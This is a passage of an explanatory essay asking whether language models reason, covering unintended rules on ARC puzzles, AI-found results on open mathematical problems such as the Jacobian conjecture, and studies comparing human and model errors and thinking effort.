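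This is evidence that the model represents something more abstract than the look of a grid, across puzzles with quite different rules. But its categories differ from the ones the benchmark's designers used to build the test. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", the concept determines which objects to change, and Qwen's internal states reflected that part least. People asked to sort the puzzles might also group them by what happens to the objects, so this doesn't necessarily set Qwen apart from them. Mondorf and colleagues add that they haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to solve anything.

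### Worse rules or different ones

Gemini's rule for the top and bottom objects fitted all the evidence Gemini had. How well such a rule works partly determines whether it is worse than the intended one or only different.

In Beger and colleagues' study, models produced the right grid much less often when they stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations than when they stated the intended one. With text and Python, o3 was right 55% of the time with unintended rules and 96% with intended ones. The figures were 54% and 95% for Gemini, and 36% and 77% for Claude. These rates are calculated from the percentages in the study.

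However, the correct grid is defined as the one the intended rule produces. When two rules fit every demonstration but give different test grids, the demonstrations don't determine which is correct. People usually choose the designers' rule because they share the designers' sense of what is natural. A solver that expected rules to depend on numbers would do better than people on a test whose designer expected the same.

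Which rule is simplest depends on the ideas a solver starts with, so preferring simpler rules, even if that is good reasoning for anyone, may not lead a model to the intended rule. "Object" is a basic idea for a person looking at a picture, but comparing two numbers may be more basic for a model reading rows of digits. The word counts in Beger and colleagues' study fit this. People's rules more often mentioned objects, shapes and lines, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

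That defence works better for some rules than for others. Gemini's rule for one puzzle about "inside and outside" was to erase a magenta cell if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as unintended because it relies on neighbouring cells rather than containment. But an area that reaches the edge without crossing a wall is outside, so the rule comes close to defining the concept.

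Other rules were clearly worse. To find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping ones, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This tends to work because covered shapes often have parts missing, but it would fail if the bottom shape was nearly whole. Gemini's rule for the top and bottom objects was less justified, since Gemini had already found the shapes and could have sorted them by height as easily as by size and then colour number.

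The models may still have been reasoning. Sorting shapes by size is a general procedure that works on any grid, so it can count as inference on accounts based only on the kind of step. Buckner's account also requires noticing the similarities that matter, as his lioness must, and a model that relies on colour numbers is using irrelevant ones.

Rules that work by coincidence are less likely to succeed on ARC-AGI-3, because a player's idea of how a game works has to hold up over many actions and several levels. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in the adapted setup is therefore better evidence of general rules than o3's score on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models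 of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result vindicating but says that nobody knows how robust the ability is. ARC Prize's analysis compares how many actions Astra and people took, not the rules they had in mind, so Astra may have mastered the games with concepts that no human player would use.

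## What solving open mathematical problems shows

Every test question described so far had a known answer before a model tried it. Even when the questions were new, the model might have trained on similar ones. An open mathematical problem has no known solution, so the training data can't contain one unless specialists have overlooked one. Unlike in ARC, the right answer also doesn't depend on which rule a designer had in mind.

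In other ways, open problems are worse evidence than tests. A test score includes failures, but attempts on open problems usually make the news only when they succeed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that early AI solutions are hard to interpret because some problems have defeated experts for decades, while others stayed open because few people tried them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the results up to July 2026 as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

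### The Jacobian conjecture

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. He had found a counterexample using the company's language model Claude Fable 5.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). Anyone who knows the output can recover the input, because the second number is y and subtracting its square from the first leaves x. This map has an inverse, which is also polynomial.

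Calculus can be used to check whether a map can be undone near a particular point. The rates at which each output changes with each input form a square table, from which one can compute a number called the Jacobian determinant. If it isn't zero at the point, different inputs near that point have different outputs. In the example, the rows of the table are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 at every point.

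According to the Jacobian conjecture, any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. In other words, if the map can be undone near every point, it can be undone as a whole. That isn't true of maps in general. For example, suppose a map takes each spot on a spiral car-park ramp to the place on the ground directly below it. The map can be undone near any spot, because neighbouring spots lie above different places, but it can't be undone as a whole, because spots exactly one floor apart lie above the same place.

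To refute the conjecture, one needs a polynomial map with a constant determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output. The map that Alpöge announced has three inputs, x, y and z. If u stands for 1 + xy, its three outputs are:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. Computing this by hand is tedious, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code to do it. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the map with a proof checker.

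The rest needs only a pencil. For the input (0, 0, −1/4), u is 1, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), u is −1/2 and 4 + 3xy is also −1/2, so the outputs are:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The input (−1, 3/2, 13/2) gives the same output again. Since three inputs share one output, the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false for three variables. It is therefore also false for more than three, but the two-variable case is still open.

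The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Finding the map is harder. It uses polynomials of degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have had degree 18, and about 1,300 coefficients had to cancel out. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

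There was also no known counterexample to copy. John Cook writes in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) that a few days after the announcement, he asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that the question was mistaken because, it said, nobody had found a counterexample.

Mathematicians have since worked out why the map behaves as it does. Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor, so three pairs of factors have the same product. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, so it stays clear which root belonged to the linear factor. So one can undo the multiplication near any pair of factors, but not for all pairs at once. Tao then showed by calculation that, with suitable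 restrictions, three ordinary coordinates can describe all the pairs. He still calls this a miracle because he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

The counterexample therefore has a structure that people can understand. But the explanation came afterwards, so it doesn't show whether Fable used this idea or found the map by some other guided search.

### Unit distances and unique games

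Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by choosing a distance that occurs in many directions. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point deep inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs is about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this is unavoidable. The model proved him wrong by constructing sets with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. According to OpenAI (2026), Will Sawin of Princeton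 later showed that δ can be 0.014.

The grid points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory. Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* explains the proof and collects nine mathematicians' views of it. In it, Sawin points out that the most natural generalisation, which uses one new number system and a growing range of numbers from it, gives exactly Erdős's old result. The model instead kept the range fixed and used systems of higher and higher degree.

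OpenAI says that this was a general-purpose model, which it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. It released what it calls an abridged chain of thought, which Quanta Magazine describes as a "rewritten summary" that two experts produced with Codex, another OpenAI model. Alon and colleagues quote a line where the model wrote that an "enormous degree" might be "a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar, one of the nine, says that most of the chain of thought consists of attempts to disprove the conjecture, although most experts believed it was true.

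In October OpenAI released a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best division, but a standard method guarantees about 88% of the best possible number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as finding the best division.

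Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years and knows the earlier attempts as well as almost anyone, read OpenAI's paper the night it came out. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published some of her messages with her first impressions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), and added that a proof checker had certified the proof. Arguments in this field often rely on a code, which writes information with so much redundancy that a few random checks can detect errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" unlike the standard ones, and called it "alien craziness". She found the paper too badly written to read without AI help, and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

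### Counterexamples and general proofs

Tim Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, misheard the unit distance news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved Erdős right. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by "trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky". A proof seemed to him more likely to require a major new idea. Gowers didn't say that the model had got lucky, and he predicted that AI would soon produce many solutions that people would find hard to explain away.

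That prediction came true within months. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. In November, Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed.

According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December. Solutions people found with AI assistance don't show what a model can do alone, and somebody had already stated all of these problems. As Gowers notes, mathematicians also build theories, formulate definitions and decide which questions are interesting. Still, the ability to solve well-known open problems no longer separates people from models.

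### From new results to reasoning

Novelty alone is poor evidence of reasoning. A computer can follow a known procedure to multiply a pair of thousand-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Solving an open problem is better evidence because nobody had a procedure for it. Even so, natural selection produced the eye without reasoning, by keeping variations that worked. A model that made enough attempts might similarly produce an occasional proof if something discarded the failures.

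The number of attempts is partly known for the October release. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation. OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. In the mathematicians' remarks on the unit distance result, Melanie Matchett Wood similarly complained that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

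The low success rate means that a mathematician who gives such a model an open problem should expect it to fail. It doesn't explain the successes, and a measure that Gowers describes helps to show why. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time t after receiving hints that take k bits to write down. Without the hints, the expert could try every possible sequence of k bits, of which there are 2ᵏ. The difficulty of finding the proof is then roughly

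2ᵏ + t.

A million attempts can replace only about 20 bits of hints, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Trying many directions can make up for not knowing which is best, but each attempt still requires an expert's ability to carry an argument through.

Gowers thinks fairly short hints would have been enough for the unit distance problem. The first would be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested a third, to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping certain prime factors bounded. So persistence may explain much of how the model found the right direction. A proof that depends on a newly invented code would presumably need longer hints.

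Another objection is that the models only recombine what others have written. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks a model trained on enough examples of reasoning can end up, in Quanta Magazine's words, "stitching together" a plausible result without having learned a general method. Even Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the unit distance model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients of the model's result to earlier work by number theorists.

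But mathematicians recombine known methods too. Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's solution. They would presumably have used the same methods, and nobody would have said they weren't reasoning.

Combining the ingredients also takes work. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample and had thought of using number systems of increasing degree, but he considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He warns against calling a proof obvious once it is finished. If "approximate retrieval" includes finding two methods from distant fields and adapting them until every step is valid, it covers much of what mathematicians do. Kambhampati can still reply that the model does this by matching patterns in text, and a finished proof can't rule that out. Moshkovitz's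 judgement of the Unique Games proof is harder to reconcile with recombination alone, at least if her first impression of the code is correct.

A model may also depend on earlier work that it doesn't mention. In October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Five experts reviewed the proof and reported in November that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak, so they devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited".

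Wood found similar gaps in the unit distance paper and explains why they are harder to interpret in a model's work than in a person's. When a mathematician doesn't cite closely related work, colleagues assume they didn't know about it and had the ideas independently. That assumption isn't safe for a language model, which is "in some sense 'familiar'" with nearly everything published. Missing citations can make the solution look further from the training data than it was. The solution still isn't a copy, because the earlier work hadn't solved the problem.

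How much these results support the claim that models reason depends on what reasoning requires. For Buckner, it requires using relevant similarities flexibly, which a model seems to do when it applies number theory to a problem about points in the plane. Boghossian's account would still require the model to take its premises to support its conclusion, and to be responsible for doing so.

### Human proofs and alien ones

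When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether the unit distance model had used outside software to check its work, he replied that it reasons "like a human would".

Some of the mathematicians' comments support him. Shankar calls the argument 'a very "human" proof', though an extremely ingenious one. Shankar also says that the model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one, a way of working that many mathematicians would recognise as their own.

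However, a proof doesn't show how it was found, and people also leave false starts out of their papers. The model produced the mathematics in one go, but people then used Codex to improve the exposition of the paper that the mathematicians read. The published chain of thought is a rewritten summary, and even the original may not reflect what produced the answer. The proof's human style is therefore weak evidence that the model found it through a human process.

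The same mathematicians also describe clear differences. Thomas Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Daniel Litt observes that mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from going through whole lists of problems. Some of these differences come from circumstances. Gowers notes that a model has less need to use its time carefully, so it can try hard to prove something that is probably false.

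Later proofs look less human. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Riemann proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for a proof checker. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take about 200 days. Such code is always much longer than an ordinary written proof, so its length alone doesn't show that the central idea is beyond people. Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof as alien is better evidence, because it concerns the idea itself. But mathematicians sometimes find each other's proofs bizarre at first, and Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample shows how an apparent miracle can come to seem fairly natural within days.

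Gowers doubts that anyone will find a mathematical ability that people have and models lack entirely. He expects any remaining difference to be in efficiency, with people perhaps exploring fewer possibilities before they find a good one. He saw no obvious sign of this difference in the unit distance model's chain of thought, but noted that each written step might have taken a lot of additional thinking.

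## How human and model errors and effort compare

A correct proof reveals little about how its author found it, because every correct proof has to follow the same rules. Mistakes can reveal more. Two pupils who both write that 7 × 8 is 56 may simply know how to multiply, but if both write 54, a teacher will suspect that they learned from the same faulty table or that one copied from the other.

Two solvers can share mistakes without reasoning alike. Suppose they use unrelated methods and each gets 90% of the questions on a test right. By chance, both will be wrong on about 1% of the questions (0.1 × 0.1). If both are wrong on 6%, something connects their mistakes, but it may only be that some questions are hard. Giving the same wrong answers is better evidence of similar reasoning, and it is better still if the mistakes follow a pattern that a particular way of thinking would produce. But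 a language model learns from human-written text, so it may repeat a common human mistake without arriving at it the way a person does.

### Believable conclusions

One well-known pattern appears when people judge arguments like this one:

- All fish can swim.
- All salmon can swim.
- Therefore, all salmon are fish.

The argument "All fish can swim. Salmon can swim. Therefore, salmon are fish" is invalid, even though its premises and conclusion are true. The premises don't rule out swimmers that aren't fish, so they don't prove that salmon are fish. Replacing "salmon" with "ducks" makes the fault obvious, because ducks can swim but aren't fish. The two arguments have the same form, yet people accept the one about salmon more readily. Psychologists call this effect of subject matter on logical judgement a content effect. Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that people with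 a time limit rely even more on whether the conclusion is plausible.

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same bias in models that predate reasoning models, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Like people, the models were more likely to label an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

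They also used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In the usual version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule to check is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. This requires turning over the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break it. People do better with a familiar rule, such as "anyone drinking beer must be an adult."

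In this experiment, people and models had to pick exactly two cards, so a guess had a one-in-six chance of being right. People did badly even with realistic rules. Those who took longer beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and the large version of Google's PaLM 2 also did significantly better with realistic rules, but two of the larger models beat chance with arbitrary rules as well.

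One might expect a system that predicts text to show a content effect. "All salmon are fish" is a more likely sentence than "all ducks are fish", and some of that difference in probability may remain whatever the premises are. People may accept a conclusion because they already believe it and see no need to check the argument. So the same bias could have different causes in people and in models.

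By 2025 the better models made few mistakes on ordinary syllogisms. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* that DeepSeek's R1 and V3 both got all 32 syllogisms right, compared with 84.6% for people, even though V3 isn't a reasoning model. The study didn't compare believable conclusions with unbelievable ones, but the two models' answers can't have been biased toward believable conclusions, since they were all correct. That bias might still appear on harder arguments.

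### Common and rare answers

Some language-model errors seem to come from the models' training and have no obvious human counterpart. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do worse when the right answer is unlikely text, even on a purely mechanical task.

One test used a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z, so "dog" becomes "qbt". The decoding procedure is the same for every sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was improbable.

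Bayes' rule helps to explain how this could happen:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer).

For a solver that has mastered the cipher, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so it doesn't matter how common the answer is. For a solver that is unsure of some letters, the factor is above zero for several answers, so a common sentence can beat the correct but unusual one. People similarly favor common words when they read a smudged one. But someone decoding letter by letter by hand has little reason to do worse on an unusual sentence.

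McCoy and colleagues later repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. Training for reasoning had reduced this unhumanlike weakness, but o1 was still more accurate and used fewer tokens when the answer or the task was common.

### Seconds and tokens

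People's mistakes appear all over the web, but the number of seconds they spend on each problem mostly doesn't. A model is therefore less likely to have copied the amount of effort people make. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda (2025) and four colleagues compared people's response times with the number of tokens R1 wrote before it answered. They used seven tasks, counting the two kinds of arithmetic separately:

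- arithmetic, with 84 problems in digits and 84 in words
- 32 syllogisms
- 20 problems about whether statements are logically consistent
- about 85 problems that require combining relations, such as working out who is tallest from a series of comparisons
- 144 short stories that call for a common-sense judgement about causes
- 400 ARC puzzles

Within a task, the correlation between token counts and people's response times averaged 0.57, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation. Squaring 0.57 gives about 0.32, so token counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in response times in a typical task. The correlation between the average token count and the average response time for each task was 0.97, and the correlation across all the individual problems was 0.92. According to MIT News, arithmetic was the least demanding task for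 both people and models, and ARC was the most demanding. The result also held for five other reasoning models.

The two highest figures are less informative than they look. The 0.97 is based on only seven points. The 0.92 depends heavily on differences between tasks. If every ARC puzzle takes both people and R1 far longer than every sum, the overall correlation will be high even if the sums that take people longest aren't the ones that take R1 longest. People's times for ARC also include the time they spend colouring in the grid. The 0.57 is the best evidence of whether the same problems are hard for people and R1.

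### Hard for any solver

Even a correlation of 0.57 within a task doesn't require people and models to have anything in common except the problems. Suppose each problem has a difficulty, such as the number of steps that any method would need. If human response times have a correlation of a with difficulty, token counts have a correlation of b with it, and the two are otherwise unrelated, then the correlation between them will be

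r = a × b.

If a and b are both 0.75, r is about 0.56. Adding three numbers takes more operations than adding two, whether on an abacus, on paper or in an electronic circuit, so all three methods would show such a correlation.

Marin Dujmović made this objection in a 2026 letter to PNAS, which published the study. According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), the letter compares a bird with a car to argue that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism. A bird and a car may both take longer over the same journeys, for example, even though they move in different ways. De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity in effort is an observed fact that needs explaining, and that they weren't claiming people and models follow the same steps. They place the similarity at the "rational" level, which concerns how a system should divide its effort given the problems it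 faces.

Accepting that reply means giving up the strongest reading of the result, but the result is still evidence against one kind of system. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every response in a list, would not need to take longer over hard problems than easy ones. A system whose effort rises with difficulty works differently from that machine, at least if the effort contributes to the answer.

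Question length, as well as difficulty, could connect response times with token counts, because a long question takes people longer to read and may give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) corrected for length. In the study, 120 people and eight models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. One story began with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ended with the performers having to make something seem like part of the act. The right choice was that Alec's phone had rung during a performance.

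Arthur chose this task because its difficulty isn't visible in the form of the question. A model might learn that some forms of syllogism are hard and write more whenever it sees one, without doing any more work. The stories give no such clue, but their length varied, and it had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times. To remove its influence, Arthur used a partial correlation. If T is the number of tokens, H the human response time and L the length of the question (all as logarithms), the partial correlation is

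(r_TH − r_TL × r_HL) / √((1 − r_TL²)(1 − r_HL²)).

If T and L had a correlation of 0.5, for instance, a correlation of 0.33 between T and H would almost disappear after controlling for L, since 0.5 × 0.67 is about 0.33.

After this correction, the correlation between tokens and response times was 0.55 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 0.33 for R1 and 0.20 for V3, so question length doesn't explain the whole resemblance. But the difference between R1 and V3 could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that R1's training in reasoning made its effort more humanlike. A single attempt is also a noisy measure of a model's effort. When Arthur averaged 25 attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with the recommended amount of randomness, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

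### Changing how much a model writes

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra tokens affect accuracy. They made gpt-oss-120b write longer or shorter chains of thought on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the chain of thought entirely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers.

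They suggest that reasoning models have trained on examples in which harder problems have longer solutions. A model could then write more for a hard problem because it learned this pattern, whether or not it needs the extra steps.

De Varda and colleagues replied that chains of thought are linked to accuracy and that their length tracks the main factors that make a problem complex. They also have a reasonable defence against part of the experiment. A person made to spend another minute on 2 + 2 won't get a better answer, so extra tokens failing to help on easy problems doesn't show that tokens never matter. The condition with no chain of thought is harder to dismiss. If a model can do a task just as well without writing anything first, the tokens it usually writes don't measure work it needed to write out.

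Harder problems give a different result. Arthur compared gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that OpenAI provides. On the third of the stories that people found hardest, the model's accuracy was 53.8% at low effort and 69.2% at high effort. High effort brought no such advantage on the easiest third.

Hu and Wang looked more closely at arithmetic, comparing addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, two-number problems with three-number ones, and one-digit numbers with two-digit ones. Across two models, two formats and three effort settings, the models wrote more tokens for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons, though some of the differences were very small. People took significantly longer over sums with carrying when the problems were in digits, but not when they were in words. The larger model's token counts showed the same pattern, which a general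 tendency to write more for hard-looking problems wouldn't easily produce.

Yueqing Hu, one of the two researchers, had earlier written his own critical letter to PNAS, arguing that the written steps may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps produce later text without reporting the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that the steps don't have to be faithful for their length to predict human effort, just as people's descriptions of their own thinking don't have to be. De Varda had already told the McGovern Institute, where the study was done, that the steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. On this point the two sides disagree mainly about whether "the cost of thinking" is a good name for the number of tokens, and less about the evidence.

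Hu and colleagues, who gave R1 and V3 the syllogisms, also found evidence against the explanation that models copy the length of solutions in their training data. They tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's chains of thought. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough, these models should have resembled people about as much as R1 did. But their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for R1 and 0.53 for the corresponding models without this training when asked to think step by step.

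Hu and colleagues go too far in concluding that humanlike effort emerges from reinforcement learning, a claim they make alongside the conclusion that imitation destroys it. V3 scored 0.56, not far below R1, so most of the resemblance was there without R1's training in reasoning. That fits the simpler explanation that working through a problem in writing takes more words when the problem has more parts.

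Hu and Wang also tested whether the resemblance depends on a model's effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort. The average correlation within tasks was between 0.51 and 0.52 at every setting, and the correlation between task averages stayed at about 0.89. Arthur found no reliable change in gpt-oss-20b either. Hu and Wang infer that a model learns during training how to divide its effort among problems, and that the setting only limits the total.

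The evidence for this is weak because the effort setting barely changed what the models wrote. On arithmetic, the chains of thought were almost equally long at high and low effort. Hu and Wang point out that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting had not changed the length. Their statistical tests favored no effect, but not conclusively.

### Giving up and carrying on

People and models can find the same problems hard but respond to them differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between problems.

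On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle. Reasoning models instead produced longer chains of thought when they failed. The ratio of effort on successes to effort on failures was about half as large for models as for people. Problems based on short stories showed a similar difference. On problems about relations, the result depended on how Wang did the analysis, and each model had made only five to eight mistakes.

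Wang's explanation is that people often give up early on a puzzle they don't expect to solve. Records of their grid edits partly support this. Among failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people gave up quickly while others worked hard. Models' failed chains of thought on the ARC puzzles contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful ones of the same length.

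This comparison can reveal a difference in process that the original correlation would miss, but that difference may not come from reasoning. People get bored and have other things to do, whereas a model stops early only if it was trained to. Each model also tried each puzzle just once, so the analysis compares different models on the same puzzle and can't show how one model's successful and failed attempts at it differ. Models don't always persist, either. In Apple's study of Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles, reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed.

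Individual cases can also depart from the overall pattern. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes research in which R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and square the result. It was also less accurate on the two-step task. A person would presumably take longer on the two-step task, since it includes squaring.

### Whether newer models make more humanlike mistakes

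As language models developed, their errors on at least one kind of problem became more like human errors, then less like them. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) describes a test of 150 questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a colony doubles in size every day and reaches its full size in 60 days, and the task is to say when it was half that size. The answer is 59 days, but many people halve 60 and say 30.

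The earliest models mostly gave answers that no attentive person would give, such as GPT-1's "a lot". Larger models began to make the mistake people tend to make, which was a sign of progress because a model has to make some sense of the question before the question can mislead it. With ChatGPT, most of the answers became correct and the resemblance to human error disappeared.

Models seem to have improved at syllogisms in a similar way. Lampinen and colleagues found biased judgements in earlier models, while R1 and V3 had perfect scores. On questions with provable answers, better models have mostly become less humanlike by making fewer of the mistakes people make. Many of their remaining errors are unlike people's. In Google's test of easy questions, models mostly went wrong by misreading pictures, the kind of task people did best.

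Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked at tasks that people do worse at when they think explicitly. One is learning from examples which strings of letters fit a hidden pattern, which people often do better by feel than by searching for rules. Reasoning step by step also made models worse at some of these tasks, by as much as 36.3 percentage points for o1-preview. Reasoning models acquired this weakness by writing out steps, and it makes them more like people who deliberate too much. Liu and colleagues caution that the processes in people and models aren't perfectly parallel.

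Models and people still get many of the same common-sense questions wrong. In Arthur's study, people chose the right explanation 82.5% of the time for stories R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time for stories it got wrong, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than recalling memorised answers.

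The errors that people and models share may instead show that some official answers are doubtful. The stories come from a collection whose makers kept the pairs of explanations that an earlier language model was worst at telling apart. If both explanations are plausible, people and models can agree and both be marked wrong. To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers could ask people to explain their choices on the questions that most models fail, then check whether the official answer still looks right.

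## What training data and rewards teach

A model that finds the same problems hard as people do may have learned how to solve them, or it may be repeating solutions from its training data. Ordinary training data makes it hard to tell which, so some researchers have generated all of a model's training data themselves. Others have estimated which training documents a model's answers depend on.

### School mathematics from scratch

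In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model with the design of GPT-2, a small early model with about 100 million weights, only on computer-generated word problems. A typical problem is to work out how many backpacks a school has, given the number of one kind of backpack in each dance studio and how other quantities depend on it. The sentences come in random order and some are irrelevant. To keep the arithmetic simple, numbers wrap round after 22, as hours do on a clock, so 17 + 13 is 7. Each training problem came with a worked solution that calculated only what was needed.

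The model couldn't have done well by memorising solution layouts. The longest training problems have at least 90 trillion possible layouts, even ignoring numbers and names, and the researchers kept the layouts used for testing out of the training data. The model solved 99% of new problems of the lengths it had trained on. Its training problems took at most 21 operations, but it also solved most problems that took 28 to 32, though accuracy fell to about 80% on the hardest.

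The model also rarely calculated anything unnecessary. Suppose a problem says that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The model would usually leave out E, which Y doesn't depend on, so it must have identified what it needed before writing. Ye and colleagues found that the network's internal state already contained this information by the end of the question. When the model did calculate something unnecessary, its internal state had usually marked that quantity as needed.

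People also plan, but they usually work backwards from the question and make notes. The model had computed which quantities depended on which before it reached the question, including ones that turned out to be irrelevant. It had learned a general procedure somewhat different from the one people use. The procedure may work only for this family of problems, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply directly to models such as GPT-4.

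### Which documents an answer depends on

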